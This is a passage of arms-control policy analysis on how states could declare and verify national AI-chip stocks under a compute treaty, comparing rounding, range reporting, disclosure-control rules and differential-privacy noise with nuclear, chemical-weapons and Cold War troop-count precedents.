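A balance can cover only recorded chips, so other governments will also look for unrecorded ones. Satellites are thought to be reliable only for finding sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Cooling towers help reveal such sites, but they are rare on small buildings. Operators have little economic reason to build them for loads under 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Ten thousand chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, well below that threshold.

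The exact limit is uncertain and could be well under 10,000 chips. The four small sites that the satellite analysis missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the analysis gives no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

A hidden site of 10,000 chips would need 116 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so satellites are roughly good enough for a ceiling at that level. They are little help with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because the 129 chips for such a run would draw about 130 kilowatts, an ordinary load for a mid-sized business.

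A cheater could also split a large run among small sites. Scher and Thiergart give a group of 5,000 chips as an example of what could take part in such a run. Three sites of that size could perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if splitting the run did not slow them down, and each would be below the satellite limit.

Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their rough upper bound for a single hidden cluster is about a million chips, the number that may have no known owner. A cluster of that size could perform 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which is above every proposed ceiling. Aircraft would give a closer view than satellites but need access to the country's airspace, and inspectors can read electricity records only if the utilities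 cooperate. A government hiding a data centre could refuse access to both the airspace and the records.

Tracking new chips would make the search easier, since governments would have to find hidden chips only once, when the treaty starts. But developers keep getting the same abilities from less compute, so the parties might later have to lower the ceiling on training compute. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would need 231 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP but only 23 days for one of 10^25. The treaty could therefore come to tolerate less error even if the number of hidden chips stayed the same.

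### Whether extra digits add assurance

The checking error is the margin within which inspectors can confirm a figure. If it is 116,000 chips for State A, inspectors can confirm a declaration of 2,013,460 no more closely than one of 2,000,000. Yet a rival that believes State A's declaration learns more from the more precise number. A total reported to the nearest 1,000 discloses 6.6 bits more than one reported to the nearest 100,000. Only an honest state gives away this extra information, because a cheat can make up the last few digits. This suggests that states should not report digits finer than the checking error, because those digits disclose information without adding assurance.

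In January 2003 Japan admitted a cumulative discrepancy of 206 kg in the plutonium accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant. A few months later it reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to discarded fuel casings. Lyman doubted that anyone could have derived such precise figures, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

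The main objection to the principle is that a precise false report is easier to disprove than a vague one. Nuclear practice gives this objection some support, since states report plutonium to the IAEA in grams even though the error at a large plant can amount to many kilograms. But those reports describe individual batches, which an inspector can weigh and compare with the delivery receipts.

The objection is strong for individual sites. Suppose State A declares 41,216 chips at one data centre and secretly moves 2,000 of them elsewhere. A technician there could contradict the declaration, and an inspector could count the racks. If State A had declared "about 40,000", neither could prove it wrong. A cheating state must also keep more details consistent when its lists are exact. Baker and colleagues suggest that interviews with staff could expose violations through inconsistencies, and detailed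 records let interviewers compare more answers.

The objection is much weaker for a national total because hardly anyone can observe the whole. A technician at one site could not tell whether 2,013,460 or 2,000,000 was correct. An official who compiled the figures could, but that official could usually expose a large violation even if the declared total were rounded. If State A had 2,129,000 chips and declared 2,000,000 to the nearest 100,000, the official would know that the correct figure was 2,100,000.

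Rounding would hide a smaller omission. If State A hid 12,900 chips, its true total would be 2,012,900, and its declaration of 2,000,000 would still be correct. The treaty could close this gap without requiring a more precise total by also requiring State A to declare that its records include every chip on its territory. The official could contradict that statement however coarse the total was, and the statement would tell a rival nothing about the size of State A's stock.

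The checking error may also shrink after a declaration, because investigators could later find a site in old satellite images and compare it with what State A reported at the time. State A therefore has a reason to record exact figures on the reporting date, even if it publishes only rounded ones.

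## National totals, ranges and rounding

A state can make a declaration less detailed by reporting one total instead of a list of entries. It can also round the total or give only the range it falls in. Either way, inspectors lose some of the information they would use to test the declaration.

### What adding up hides

State A's officials would start from a list with an entry for each chip type at each site on each reporting date, with each entry naming the owner. They can add up the entries across chip types, sites, reporting dates or owners.

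| Added up over | What a rival no longer sees | What inspectors can no longer use |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Addresses and the size of the largest cluster | Figures that a visit to one building could disprove |
| Owners | Which companies and ministries hold the chips | Company accounts that should match the declaration |
| Chip types | The mix of old and new, foreign and domestic chips | A separate balance for each model |
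| Time | Peaks, pauses and sudden purchases | Dates that should match shipments and power use |

A government can collect detailed reports from companies and send only national totals to a treaty body. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly works this way. Under the US regulation *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, companies too small to declare their plants still report their imports and exports to the US government. Officials add these reports into national figures but do not pass on facility-specific information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.

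A state that applies a reporting threshold to each firm before adding up its national total can understate that total. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives an example in which two countries ask each trader to report only transfers above the treaty's limit for the national total. Several exporters are below it, so the exporting country declares 1.2 tonnes of a chemical while the importing country declares 2.6 tonnes, even though nobody has lied. The same thing could happen with chips if State A excused firms with fewer than 1,000 from reporting. If a thousand firms had 200 chips each, State A would understate its stock by 200,000 chips, or 10%.

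A combined total in H100-equivalents hides how modern the hardware is, because many slow chips and a few fast ones can add up to the same number. States avoid this problem under the Chemical Weapons Convention by reporting each listed chemical separately instead of converting the amounts into a common unit of toxicity.

Adding up over time matters most for figures on use, because a quarterly total can't show a single large training run. States usually report a stock as of one date, and goods in transit on that date are hard to count consistently. The OPCW describes shipments that leave one country in December and arrive in another in January. The exporter declares them in one year and the importer in the next, so the two countries' figures don't match in either year. If State A's 300,000 imported chips each spent two weeks in transit, about 11,500 would be in transit on any reporting date,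 nearly enough to complete a 10^26 training run in 90 days.

### When a total gives away its largest owner

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they publish an industry's turnover, because a reader may work out what one firm earned. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) is the current European guide to preventing this. The simplest safeguard is to publish a total only if at least three firms contribute to it. If only two contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's exactly. A dominance rule also blocks any total in which one firm's share is too large, for example 60% or more, unless that firm gives written permission.

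The p% rule tests the danger more directly. A total is unsafe if its second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contribution to within p%. The second-largest contributor is the most dangerous insider because it already knows more of the remainder than anyone else does. It subtracts its own figure from the total and treats the result as the largest firm's, so its error is whatever the smaller contributors hold:

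**error = (total − largest − second largest) ÷ largest**

Suppose three owners hold State A's chips: 1,200,000, 600,000 and 200,000 respectively. The second-largest owner can estimate the largest owner's holding by subtracting its own 600,000 from the national total of 2,000,000. The result, 1,400,000, is 200,000 too high, an error of 16.7%. The total therefore passes a rule requiring an error of at least 15% but fails one requiring 20%, under which the owners other than the two largest would need at least 240,000 chips between them. The total has the required three contributors but also fails the 60% dominance rule, because the largest owner holds 60% of the chips.

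If State A's second-largest chip owner publishes its count for investors, every foreign government can subtract that from the declared national total to estimate the largest owner's count. The largest owner might then lobby against the treaty to protect this commercial secret, even if State A's government did not object to declaring the total.

The rule can fail because it assumes that the snooper knows only one contribution. If both large owners published their holdings, anyone could work out that the third had exactly 200,000. The third owner might be the armed forces, and the calculation would then reveal as much as subtracting known sites.

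A statistical office can withhold an unsafe total or merge it with another. A treaty party that owes only one figure cannot withhold it, but could merge it with an ally's by reporting jointly. If State A filed with an ally whose 1,000,000 chips belonged to many small owners, the second-largest owner would overestimate the largest owner's chip count by 100%. The joint figure would be enough to check a cap on the alliance, but not a separate cap on State A.

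Rounding also makes the largest owner's holding harder to infer. If State A rounds its total to the nearest 100,000, the true figure could be as high as 2,050,000. The second owner can then conclude only that the largest has at most 1,450,000 chips, which is 20.8% above the truth. With rounding to the nearest 500,000, the margin rises to 37.5%. The second owner's best guess would still be 1,400,000, but it would be less certain.

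Japan's plutonium accounts are an example of combining owners' figures. *Reference Material*, a note by Matsukubo for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that from the end of 2022 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission stopped giving details for each facility and process and instead combined the holdings of Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. By the p% rule, this protects neither owner from the other, because there are only two. It does hide the split from the public, and Matsukubo expects the data to become more obscure once the Rokkasho reprocessing plant is finished.

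### Rounding a national total

A figure rounded to the nearest 100,000 tells a reader that the truth lies within 50,000 on either side, so it amounts to a range report with the middle of the range as its label. Suppose again that a rival places State A's total between 1,000,000 and 3,000,000. State A declares 2,000,000 in every row of the table:

| Rounded to the nearest | Rival's new range | Disclosure | Chips State A could add without changing its report |
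|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 bits | 500 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 4.3 bits | 50,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 2 bits | 250,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 bit | 500,000 |

Rounding to the nearest 500,000 instead of the nearest 100,000 reduces State A's disclosure by 2.3 bits and gives it room for another 200,000 unreported chips. The disclosure would be higher if the declared figure fell at the edge of the rival's estimate. For example, if the estimate ended at 3,000,000 and a country declared 3,000,000 to the nearest 500,000, the rival could narrow the total to between 2,750,000 and 3,000,000, a disclosure of 3 bits.

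The fewer chips inspectors could miss, the more coarsely a state can round its total, because both errors count against the same tolerance. For a cap of 2,500,000 chips with a tolerance of 250,000, rounding to the nearest 500,000 could introduce an error of 250,000, which is the whole tolerance. If inspectors could also miss 116,000 chips, as in the example balance, 134,000 would remain for rounding. State A could then round to about the nearest 250,000, which would disclose 3 bits of information.

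The cap also has to fall on the boundary between two rounding ranges, or a state slightly over it could round down to a compliant figure. Drafters can prevent this by having states always round up, for example to the next 500,000. A report of 2,500,000 would then mean more than 2,000,000 and no more than 2,500,000, and any violator would have to report at least 3,000,000.

Rounding a total hides little if the state publishes finer figures beside it. A joint estimate by the CIA and military intelligence (CIA 1974) put Soviet tanks in Central Europe at 7,100 in East Germany, 650 in Poland and 1,330 in Czechoslovakia, with a total of 9,100. The parts add up to 9,080, and the estimate included a footnote saying that they might not match the total because of rounding. Anyone could get the less rounded total by adding up the parts. If State A rounded its total to the nearest 500,000 but each of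 its three owners' holdings to the nearest 100,000, the owners' figures would place the total within 150,000 of 2,000,000, rather than within 250,000. A treaty would also need a footnote like the CIA's, so that a gap caused by rounding did not look like a false declaration.

### The plutonium declarations

Governments already publish rounded national totals for a sensitive material. In late 1997 nine states, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, told the IAEA that they would follow common guidelines on civilian plutonium. The agency circulated the guidelines as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998). Each government agreed to publish its holdings once a year, as of 31 December.

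On one form, governments report national totals of plutonium not yet used as fuel, rounded to 100 kg, with any quantity under 50 kg "reported as such". The form has separate lines for plutonium in stores at reprocessing plants, in the course of manufacture, in finished fuel, and held elsewhere. Governments report the plutonium inside spent reactor fuel on a second form, rounded to 1,000 kg, because it is harder to use and they only estimate the amount. Neither form has a line for individual sites or companies, or for the grade of the plutonium.

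A hundred kilograms is more than twelve of the 8-kg "significant quantities" that the IAEA uses for its inspections, so a state could lose enough plutonium for several bombs without changing its published total. The guidelines give transparency and public understanding as the purpose of publication, and states that accept full safeguards separately file much more detailed accounts with the IAEA. However, those accounts do not cover everything. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) adds up the latest returns to about 379 tonnes, of which only 146 are under IAEA or European safeguards. For the other 232 tonnes, outsiders depend heavily on what governments choose to publish.

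The form handles foreign ownership well, with separate lines for plutonium that belongs to foreigners, that a state keeps abroad, or that is in international shipment. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes but has only 8.6 tonnes at home. The Panel traces another 21.7 tonnes to Britain and 14.1 tonnes to France, and both countries declare the foreign plutonium they store. A compute declaration could use the same lines for chips that companies own or rent abroad, which would reduce double counting.

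Lines for foreign-owned stock can also reveal the holdings of states that do not report. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, says Italy is among several countries that hold separated plutonium but stay outside the arrangement. The Panel puts Italy's plutonium in Britain at 1.58 tonnes, which is part of the foreign stock that Britain declares.

Governments have used their freedom to choose how precisely they declare their plutonium. The first American return, in the IAEA's *Annual Figures for Holdings of Civil Unirradiated Plutonium* for 1997, rounded to 1,000 kg, although the form asks for 100 kg. The IAEA circular for 1998 shows the United States rounding to 100 kg but still giving no figure for amounts under 500 kg. Switzerland became more precise, declaring "less than 50 kg" in 2015 and less than 2 kg since 2016, which narrows the possible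 range by a factor of 25, or 4.6 bits. Belgium declares "not zero, but less than 50 kg" for one part of its stock, which confirms that some plutonium exists but reveals little else about the amount.

Governments are not obliged to keep filing returns. China last reported its stock of civil plutonium for the end of 2016, when it held 40.9 kg. By March 2026 it had filed none of the next eight annual returns, so its returns don't show how much the stock has grown since. The United States skipped its return for 2023, but its 2024 return contained some of the missing figures, because the form asks for the previous year's numbers in brackets. A compute treaty could easily copy this feature, and a state that missed one report would then have to supply the missing figures in the next or omit them again.

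What counts as civilian also affects the totals. China and Russia said in 1997 that they would include plutonium no longer needed for defence only after transferring it to peaceful uses. A compute declaration limited to civilian chips would need a similar rule for military data centres that move to civilian use, or the national total could jump without any new chips.

### Equal and proportional ranges

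Rounding gives every country ranges of the same width. Drafters could instead use proportional ranges, where each upper limit is a fixed multiple of the lower one. If the ranges doubled, for example, the limits might be 100,000, 200,000, 400,000, 800,000, 1,600,000 and 3,200,000 chips.

The table compares State A with a country one-sixteenth its size. The rival's highest estimate for each is three times its lowest.

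| | State A | Smaller country |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 2,000,000 | 125,000 |
| Rival's estimate | 1,000,000–3,000,000 | 62,500–187,500 |
| Report to the nearest 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 2 bits | None |
| Report in doubling ranges | 1,600,000–3,200,000 | 100,000–200,000 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Ranges of equal width put nearly all the exposure on large states, while doubling ranges spread it evenly. Large states might therefore prefer doubling ranges, but these would give other parties little assurance. With doubling ranges, State A could add almost 1,200,000 chips without changing its report, and the smaller country could add 75,000. State A's additional chips would be enough for nine clusters that could each complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

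The better kind of range depends on the treaty rule. A forbidden run takes the same number of chips in every country, so a ceiling on single runs calls for ranges of equal width. Proportional ranges much narrower than a factor of two suit an agreement to preserve the balance between states, because an extra 100,000 chips would hardly affect State A's position but would nearly double the smaller country's strength.

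The Chemical Weapons Convention uses ranges that widen roughly in proportion to the amount reported. Part VIII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large amounts but which can also serve as weapons or ingredients for them. States must declare each site that produces more than 30 tonnes of such a chemical in a year and give its output in one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000.

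The annex provides for inspections only at sites that make more than 200 tonnes, which is also the boundary between the two lowest ranges. An official can normally tell from the range alone whether a site is open to routine inspection. A compute treaty could similarly set its cap at the boundary between two ranges.

Governments also chose coarser ranges where they saw less danger. Under Part IX, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sites that make other organic chemicals report output in three ranges: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000, and above 10,000. Plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine report in four ranges, with an extra cutoff at 200 tonnes.

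Other governments do not automatically receive even the ranges that inspectors get. A state that asks the OPCW for the list of Schedule 3 sites gets their names, addresses and main activities and the chemicals they make, but not how much they make.

States also declare national totals for each Schedule 3 chemical, which leaves a gap in this protection. If a country has only one site that makes a chemical, its national total is that site's output, and anyone with access to both documents can use the total instead of the range. A total with one contributor fails the p% rule at any value of p, so applying that rule would have revealed the problem.

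National totals have also been less reliable than they look. The OPCW compares what exporters and importers declare, and it queries Schedule 3 mismatches of more than 30 tonnes. Its guidance lists mostly innocent causes. Some officials confuse litres with kilograms, or kilograms with tonnes. Others use a comma as the decimal point, so 1,500 tonnes, meaning one and a half, is read as fifteen hundred. States agreed in October 2002 to make their data more consistent, according to the UK government's *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals*. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) still found that discrepancies made the trade hard to track. Chip declarations would also require converting many models into H100-equivalents, so early mismatches would be weak evidence of cheating.

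### The boundary problem

A range report reveals much more than its width suggests when the reported range changes. Suppose State A's stock doubles every year, and it reports each quarter in doubling ranges. It then grows by about 19% a quarter. A rival that knows the growth rate can draw a conclusion from every report:

| Report | True total | Declared range | What the rival can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
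| Start | 2,000,000 | 1.6–3.2 million | 1.6–3.0 million |
| After 3 months | 2,380,000 | 1.6–3.2 million | 1.9–3.2 million |
| After 6 months | 2,830,000 | 1.6–3.2 million | 2.3–3.2 million |
| After 9 months | 3,360,000 | 3.2–6.4 million | 3.2–3.8 million |

At nine months, the rival knows that State A had fewer than 3.2 million chips in the previous quarter and has at least 3.2 million now. One quarter's growth could have raised the total to at most 3.8 million. The declared range is 3.2 million chips wide, but the rival has narrowed the total to within about 19%, which is 2.4 bits more information than the range alone provides. The rival keeps this advantage because it can apply the growth rate to later quarters.

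The rival also learns from the unchanged reports. By the sixth month, State A has grown so much without leaving its range that its starting stock cannot have been near the top.

This depends on knowing the growth rate, which the rival might estimate from imports or from the reports themselves. If State A crosses one limit and then, four reports later, crosses the next one, its stock has doubled in between 9 and 15 months. The rival could then work backwards to estimate the totals that State A had hidden in earlier years.

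When a state's stock grows more slowly, it crosses into a new range less often, but each crossing reveals the total more precisely. At the 15% annual growth in the earlier example, State A's stock would grow 3.6% in a quarter, so a crossing would reveal the total to within 3.6%, and crossings would happen about once every five years. Crossings are less of a problem with narrow ranges, because they add little to what the ranges already disclose.

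Drafters could reduce the leak by letting neighbouring ranges overlap. Suppose a state with between 3.2 and 3.8 million chips could report either the lower or the upper range. If State A moved from the lower range to the upper, its rival would learn only that State A has at least 3.2 million chips now and had no more than 3.8 million a quarter earlier. After allowing for growth, the rival's upper limit for the current total would be 4.5 million instead of 3.8 million. Other parties would have less assurance, because State A could have 600,000 more chips before it had to change its report.

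### Troop totals in the Vienna talks

Coarse figures work best when someone can check the exact ones behind them. From 1973 to 1989, twelve NATO countries and seven Warsaw Pact countries met in Vienna for the mutual and balanced force reductions (MBFR) talks, which covered troop cuts in Central Europe. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling, so the cuts depended on how many soldiers each side already had. The CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* describes manpower as the principal "currency" of the negotiations.

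In November 1973, NATO told the conference that the Pact had about 925,000 ground troops to NATO's 777,000. The Pact gave no figures until the summer of 1976, when it declared 805,000. A CIA (1976) briefing that August put the Pact's ground troops at 950,000 and NATO's at 790,000, a gap of 160,000. Using the Pact's figure for its own troops, the gap was only 15,000. The 145,000 troops in dispute therefore made up almost the whole imbalance that NATO wanted to remove.

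Neither side could go and count the other's soldiers. The mismatch might have come from a false declaration, a different rule about which units to include, or a mistake in the Western estimate, and the negotiators could not tell which from two totals. A list of units would have given them somewhere to start looking.

The Western estimate had also been unsteady. In July 1973 two officials of the US National Security Council warned Henry Kissinger that the data behind the American position were "turning to jelly". The CIA had just reported 70,000, and possibly 120,000, more Soviet ground troops in the area than before. Their memorandum is in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a volume of American diplomatic documents. The revision was between half and four-fifths as large as the later dispute with the Pact. NATO's members also had to agree on numbers among themselves. Instructions in the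 CIA files told an American delegation to record a formal reservation if an allied conference adopted totals much higher than those it had agreed in June.

The choice of unit affected how unequal NATO and the Warsaw Pact looked. By the CIA's count in 1976, the Pact had about 20% more men than NATO, but twice as many tanks and 58 divisions to NATO's 25. Each count was accurate for what it measured, and a negotiator could choose the one that best supported his case. Negotiators of a compute treaty could choose in the same way among the number of chips, their speed and their memory.

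Both alliances tended to guard their own figures more closely than their estimates of the other side. NATO presented its 1976 update to the conference without publishing it. In 1978 the British defence secretary told Parliament, according to Hansard, that it was "not the usual practice to publish details of NATO force strengths". In the same answer he estimated that the Pact had added about 1,000 tanks in the area since 1973.

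The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty. That January, the Pact published figures for its forces across Europe. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported that the Pact declared 3.6 million troops, more than NATO's estimate of 3.1 million, mainly because the Pact's figure included its navies and air forces and NATO's estimate did not. The Pact also listed 59,500 tanks, against NATO's estimate of 51,500. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* quoted an American official who called the numbers "in the right ballpark", and reported that others thought they could help negotiators reach early agreement in a new round of talks that March.

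Coarser reporting would not have rescued the Vienna talks. If the alliances had rounded to the nearest 500,000 men in 1976, the Pact's count of its own troops (805,000), the CIA's estimate of them (950,000) and NATO's count of its own troops (790,000) would all have become 1,000,000. That would have ended the argument over data, but it would also have hidden the imbalance that the negotiators had met to discuss.

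## Adding random noise and differential privacy

State A could also hide its exact total by adding a random number, called noise, to it. If it has 2,000,000 chips and the random number is −83,000, it declares 1,917,000. Other governments know how large the noise usually is, but not which number State A drew. A small purchase never moves the declared figure by 500,000 chips, as it can with rounding, because there are no range boundaries to cross. Differential privacy is a theory from computer science for calculating how much noise will hide a given fact.

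### How differential privacy works

Survey researchers use a simple form of the idea to ask about illegal behaviour. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A guilty person then says "yes" three times in four and an innocent one says it one time in four. A "yes" doesn't prove that a respondent is guilty, but the researcher can still estimate what share are. If 30% say "yes", about 10% are guilty.

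Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, turned this into a general method in 2006. They assume that a trusted server holds a database with one entry for each person. When someone asks for a figure, the server returns the true answer plus noise. The method is differentially private if no single entry has much effect on the chance of getting any particular answer:

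**chance of an answer with the entry ≤ e^ε × chance of the same answer without it**

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and policymakers choose the value of ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy. The coin survey has a factor of 3, so its ε is about 1.1. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance that an entry was in the database could become at most 73% sure that it was.

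The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one entry can change the true answer:

**noise scale = sensitivity ÷ ε**

The server draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. Moving one scale further from zero makes a draw 2.7 times less likely. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is 1.41 times the scale.

Suppose State A wants to hide whether it has a certain site with 100,000 chips. It has 2,000,000 chips including the site and 1,900,000 without it. At ε = 1 the noise scale is 100,000 chips. A declared figure of 1,950,000 is equally far from both totals, so a rival learns nothing about the site from it. A figure of 2,200,000 is closer to the larger total by 100,000, or one noise scale, so it is 2.7 times as likely if the site exists. No declared figure can be more than 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the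 other.

Dwork and colleagues prove that this limit holds however much the outsider already knows. Even a rival that had found every other chip in State A could not be sure whether the last site exists. Further analysis of a published figure cannot weaken its protection, but publishing more figures can, because their ε values add up.

### Hiding a site or hiding the total

Dwork and colleagues wanted analysts to learn about a population while each contributor stayed private. In a count of millions of people, one person changes the answer by one, so noise with a scale of one hides anybody at ε = 1 and hardly affects the statistics. A compute declaration has a single contributor, the state, and its total may be the very thing it wants to hide. Drafters therefore have to decide which fact the noise should conceal. For State A at ε = 1, the choices look like this:

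| Fact to hide | Sensitivity (chips) | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of State A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm with 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1,400 | 0.07% |
| A cluster that could do a 10^26 run in 90 days | 12,900 | 18,200 | 0.9% |
| A site with 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 141,000 | 7% |
| The largest owner's 1,200,000 chips | 1,200,000 | 1,700,000 | 85% |
| The whole total | 2,000,000 | 2,800,000 | 141% |

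Adding noise can protect small firms with almost no loss of accuracy in the declared total. Hiding the whole total would take so much noise that a rival could hardly tell 2,000,000 chips from none, which would make the declaration useless. With that much noise, State A would have an 18% chance of declaring a negative number of chips.

Random noise can hide a 100,000-chip site, but it makes the reported total much less accurate. It would help open countries most, because rivals can subtract those countries' published sites from an exact total. With a typical error of 141,000 chips in the total, a rival could not tell whether any chips were left over.

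Adding noise at this level discloses about as much as rounding to the nearest 500,000 chips. If a rival believes State A's total is between 1,000,000 and 3,000,000, the noisy figure gives the rival about 1.9 bits of information on average, and the rounded figure gives 2 bits. The typical error is 141,000 chips with noise and 144,000 with rounding. But a rounded figure is never off by more than 250,000 chips, while a noisy one is off by more than that in 8% of declarations.

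Drafters could cap the error at 500,000 chips in either direction by redrawing any noise beyond that. This weakens the privacy guarantee slightly. State A could declare up to 2,500,000 chips with the site but only 2,400,000 without it, so a figure between the two would prove that the site exists. The chance of that is about 0.6%. A looser definition of differential privacy permits such disclosures and limits their probability with a second parameter, δ (delta).

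### Repeated declarations

Noise protects a state much less if the state reports regularly. Suppose State A's stock stays the same and it adds fresh noise to its total every quarter. The errors go in both directions, so a rival can reduce them by averaging the declarations. After 16 declarations, or four years, the standard deviation of the average is 141,000 ÷ √16, or about 35,000 chips. The median of the 16 figures would be an even better estimate.

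A growing stock gives some protection, but not much. If the rival assumes steady growth and fits a straight line through the 16 figures, the standard deviation is about 68,000 chips for its estimate of the latest total and about 31,000 for its estimate of yearly growth. State A's stock grew by 300,000 in the example year, so the rival would know its growth rate quite well, even though each declaration on its own hides a large site.

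In the formal accounting, 16 declarations at ε = 1 add up to ε = 16, which allows the rival's odds to change by a factor of almost nine million. To keep the combined value at 1, State A would have to use ε = 1/16 each time. The noise in each figure would then have a standard deviation of 2.3 million chips, more than State A's total.

One remedy is to draw the noise once and reuse it. If State A draws −80,000, it declares 1,920,000 every quarter while its stock stays the same, so the rival learns nothing by averaging the declarations. However, the declarations then reveal the exact size of any change in the stock. When State A opens a site with 100,000 chips, the declared figure rises to 2,020,000, which reveals the size of the site. A defector who revealed one quarter's true total would also reveal the noise, and the rival could then correct all the other declarations.

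State A could instead keep the same noise until its stock has changed by 100,000 chips, then draw new noise. Since its stock grows by 300,000 chips a year, it would draw three times a year instead of four, which hardly helps. Reusing noise works well only for a stock that rarely changes.

Another remedy is for a state to declare a noisy opening total, then a noisy figure each quarter for the chips added or removed. A site that opens affects only one entry in the series, so the whole series can keep ε = 1 with a noise scale of 100,000. Here too, the rival can't average out the noise, because each figure measures something different. But adding up the figures to get the current total also adds up their errors. After 13 declarations, the error in that total has a standard deviation of about 510,000.

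Computer scientists have designed mechanisms for "continual counting" to slow this build-up. The best-known approach adds noise to the totals for blocks of one, two, four, eight and sixteen quarters. The total after 13 quarters is then the sum of an eight-quarter block, a four-quarter block and a single quarter, so it contains three noisy numbers instead of thirteen. But each quarter's change appears in five blocks, so the noise on every block has to be five times as large. For State A, the standard deviation after 13 quarters would be 1.2 million chips, which is higher than with the simple method.

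With Laplace noise, the blocks give better results only after more than a thousand declarations, which would take about three years with daily reports and more than 250 years with quarterly ones. Other kinds of noise reach that point sooner but give a slightly weaker guarantee. Continual counting works well when a computer publishes a running count thousands of times, but it does little for a treaty with four declarations a year.

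### Protecting nearby totals more than distant ones

There is a more natural way to think about a single national total. The same Laplace noise makes close totals hard to tell apart and distant ones easy. In general, a noisy declaration changes the odds between two possible totals by at most this factor:

**e^(difference between the totals ÷ noise scale)**

This comes from a step in Dwork and colleagues' proof, and researchers have built variants of differential privacy on it. One use is to blur a phone's location so that a service can see which district the user is in, but not which house. With a noise scale of 100,000 chips, the factor is at most about 1.6 for totals of 2,000,000 and 2,050,000, 20 for totals of 2,000,000 and 2,300,000, and 22,000 for totals of 2,000,000 and 3,000,000. A government that accepts rivals knowing roughly how many chips it has would find this more useful than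 a promise about individual sites. Repeated declarations remain a problem because the factors multiply.

The noise can also be proportional to a state's total. State A could multiply its total by a random factor that is typically within 7% of 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 141,000 chips. For a country with 125,000 chips, the standard deviation would be only 8,800. With noise of a fixed size, it would be 141,000 for both countries, and the smaller one would have a 14% chance of declaring a negative number. Proportional noise avoids this problem, but it cannot hide the smaller country's only large site. If that site held 100,000 of the 125,000 chips, the declared total would plainly show that they existed.

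### The chance of catching an excess

Suppose a treaty caps each state at 2,500,000 chips, and a country with 2,600,000 declares its total with a noise scale of 100,000. Assume the figure behind the noise is true, for example because it comes from an inspectors' count. Without noise, the declaration would reveal the violation. With noise, the other parties need an alarm line above the cap, or an honest country exactly at the cap would look like a violator half the time. To limit false alarms for that honest country to 5%, they have to set the line 230,000 chips above the cap. The country with 2,600,000 chips then has only a 14% chance of crossing the line in any one declaration.

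Differential privacy limits how much 100,000 chips can change the probability of any result, including an alarm. At ε = 1, an excess of that size can raise a 5% chance of an alarm by a factor of at most 2.7, to about 14%. No alarm rule can do better at this level of privacy. The parties therefore have to choose between hiding a group of chips from rivals and detecting it in the declared total.

| ε for 100,000 chips | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest change in a rival's odds | Chance of catching the excess |
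|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 283,000 | 1.6 times | 8% |
| 1 | 141,000 | 2.7 times | 14% |
| 2 | 71,000 | 7.4 times | 37% |
| 4.6 | 31,000 | 100 times | 95% |
| No noise | 0 | No limit | 100% |

The figures leave out inspectors' own errors, which would lower the chance of detection further. A good chance of detection requires an ε of more than 4, and at that level the noise hides little.

Repeated declarations help the inspectors as much as they help a rival. By averaging 16 quarterly declarations, inspectors would have about an 88% chance of catching a constant excess of 100,000 chips, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, but the violation would be four years old by then. Rounding up to the next 500,000 works much better for this rule, because it would expose the violation in the first report while disclosing about as much information.

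### Who draws the noise

Dwork and colleagues could assume a trusted server because a statistical office has little reason to falsify its random numbers, but a state that has broken a treaty has a reason to. A state with 2,600,000 chips could claim to have drawn noise of −150,000 and declare 2,450,000, just below the cap. Honestly drawn noise would be that low or lower 11% of the time, so the figure would not look suspicious.

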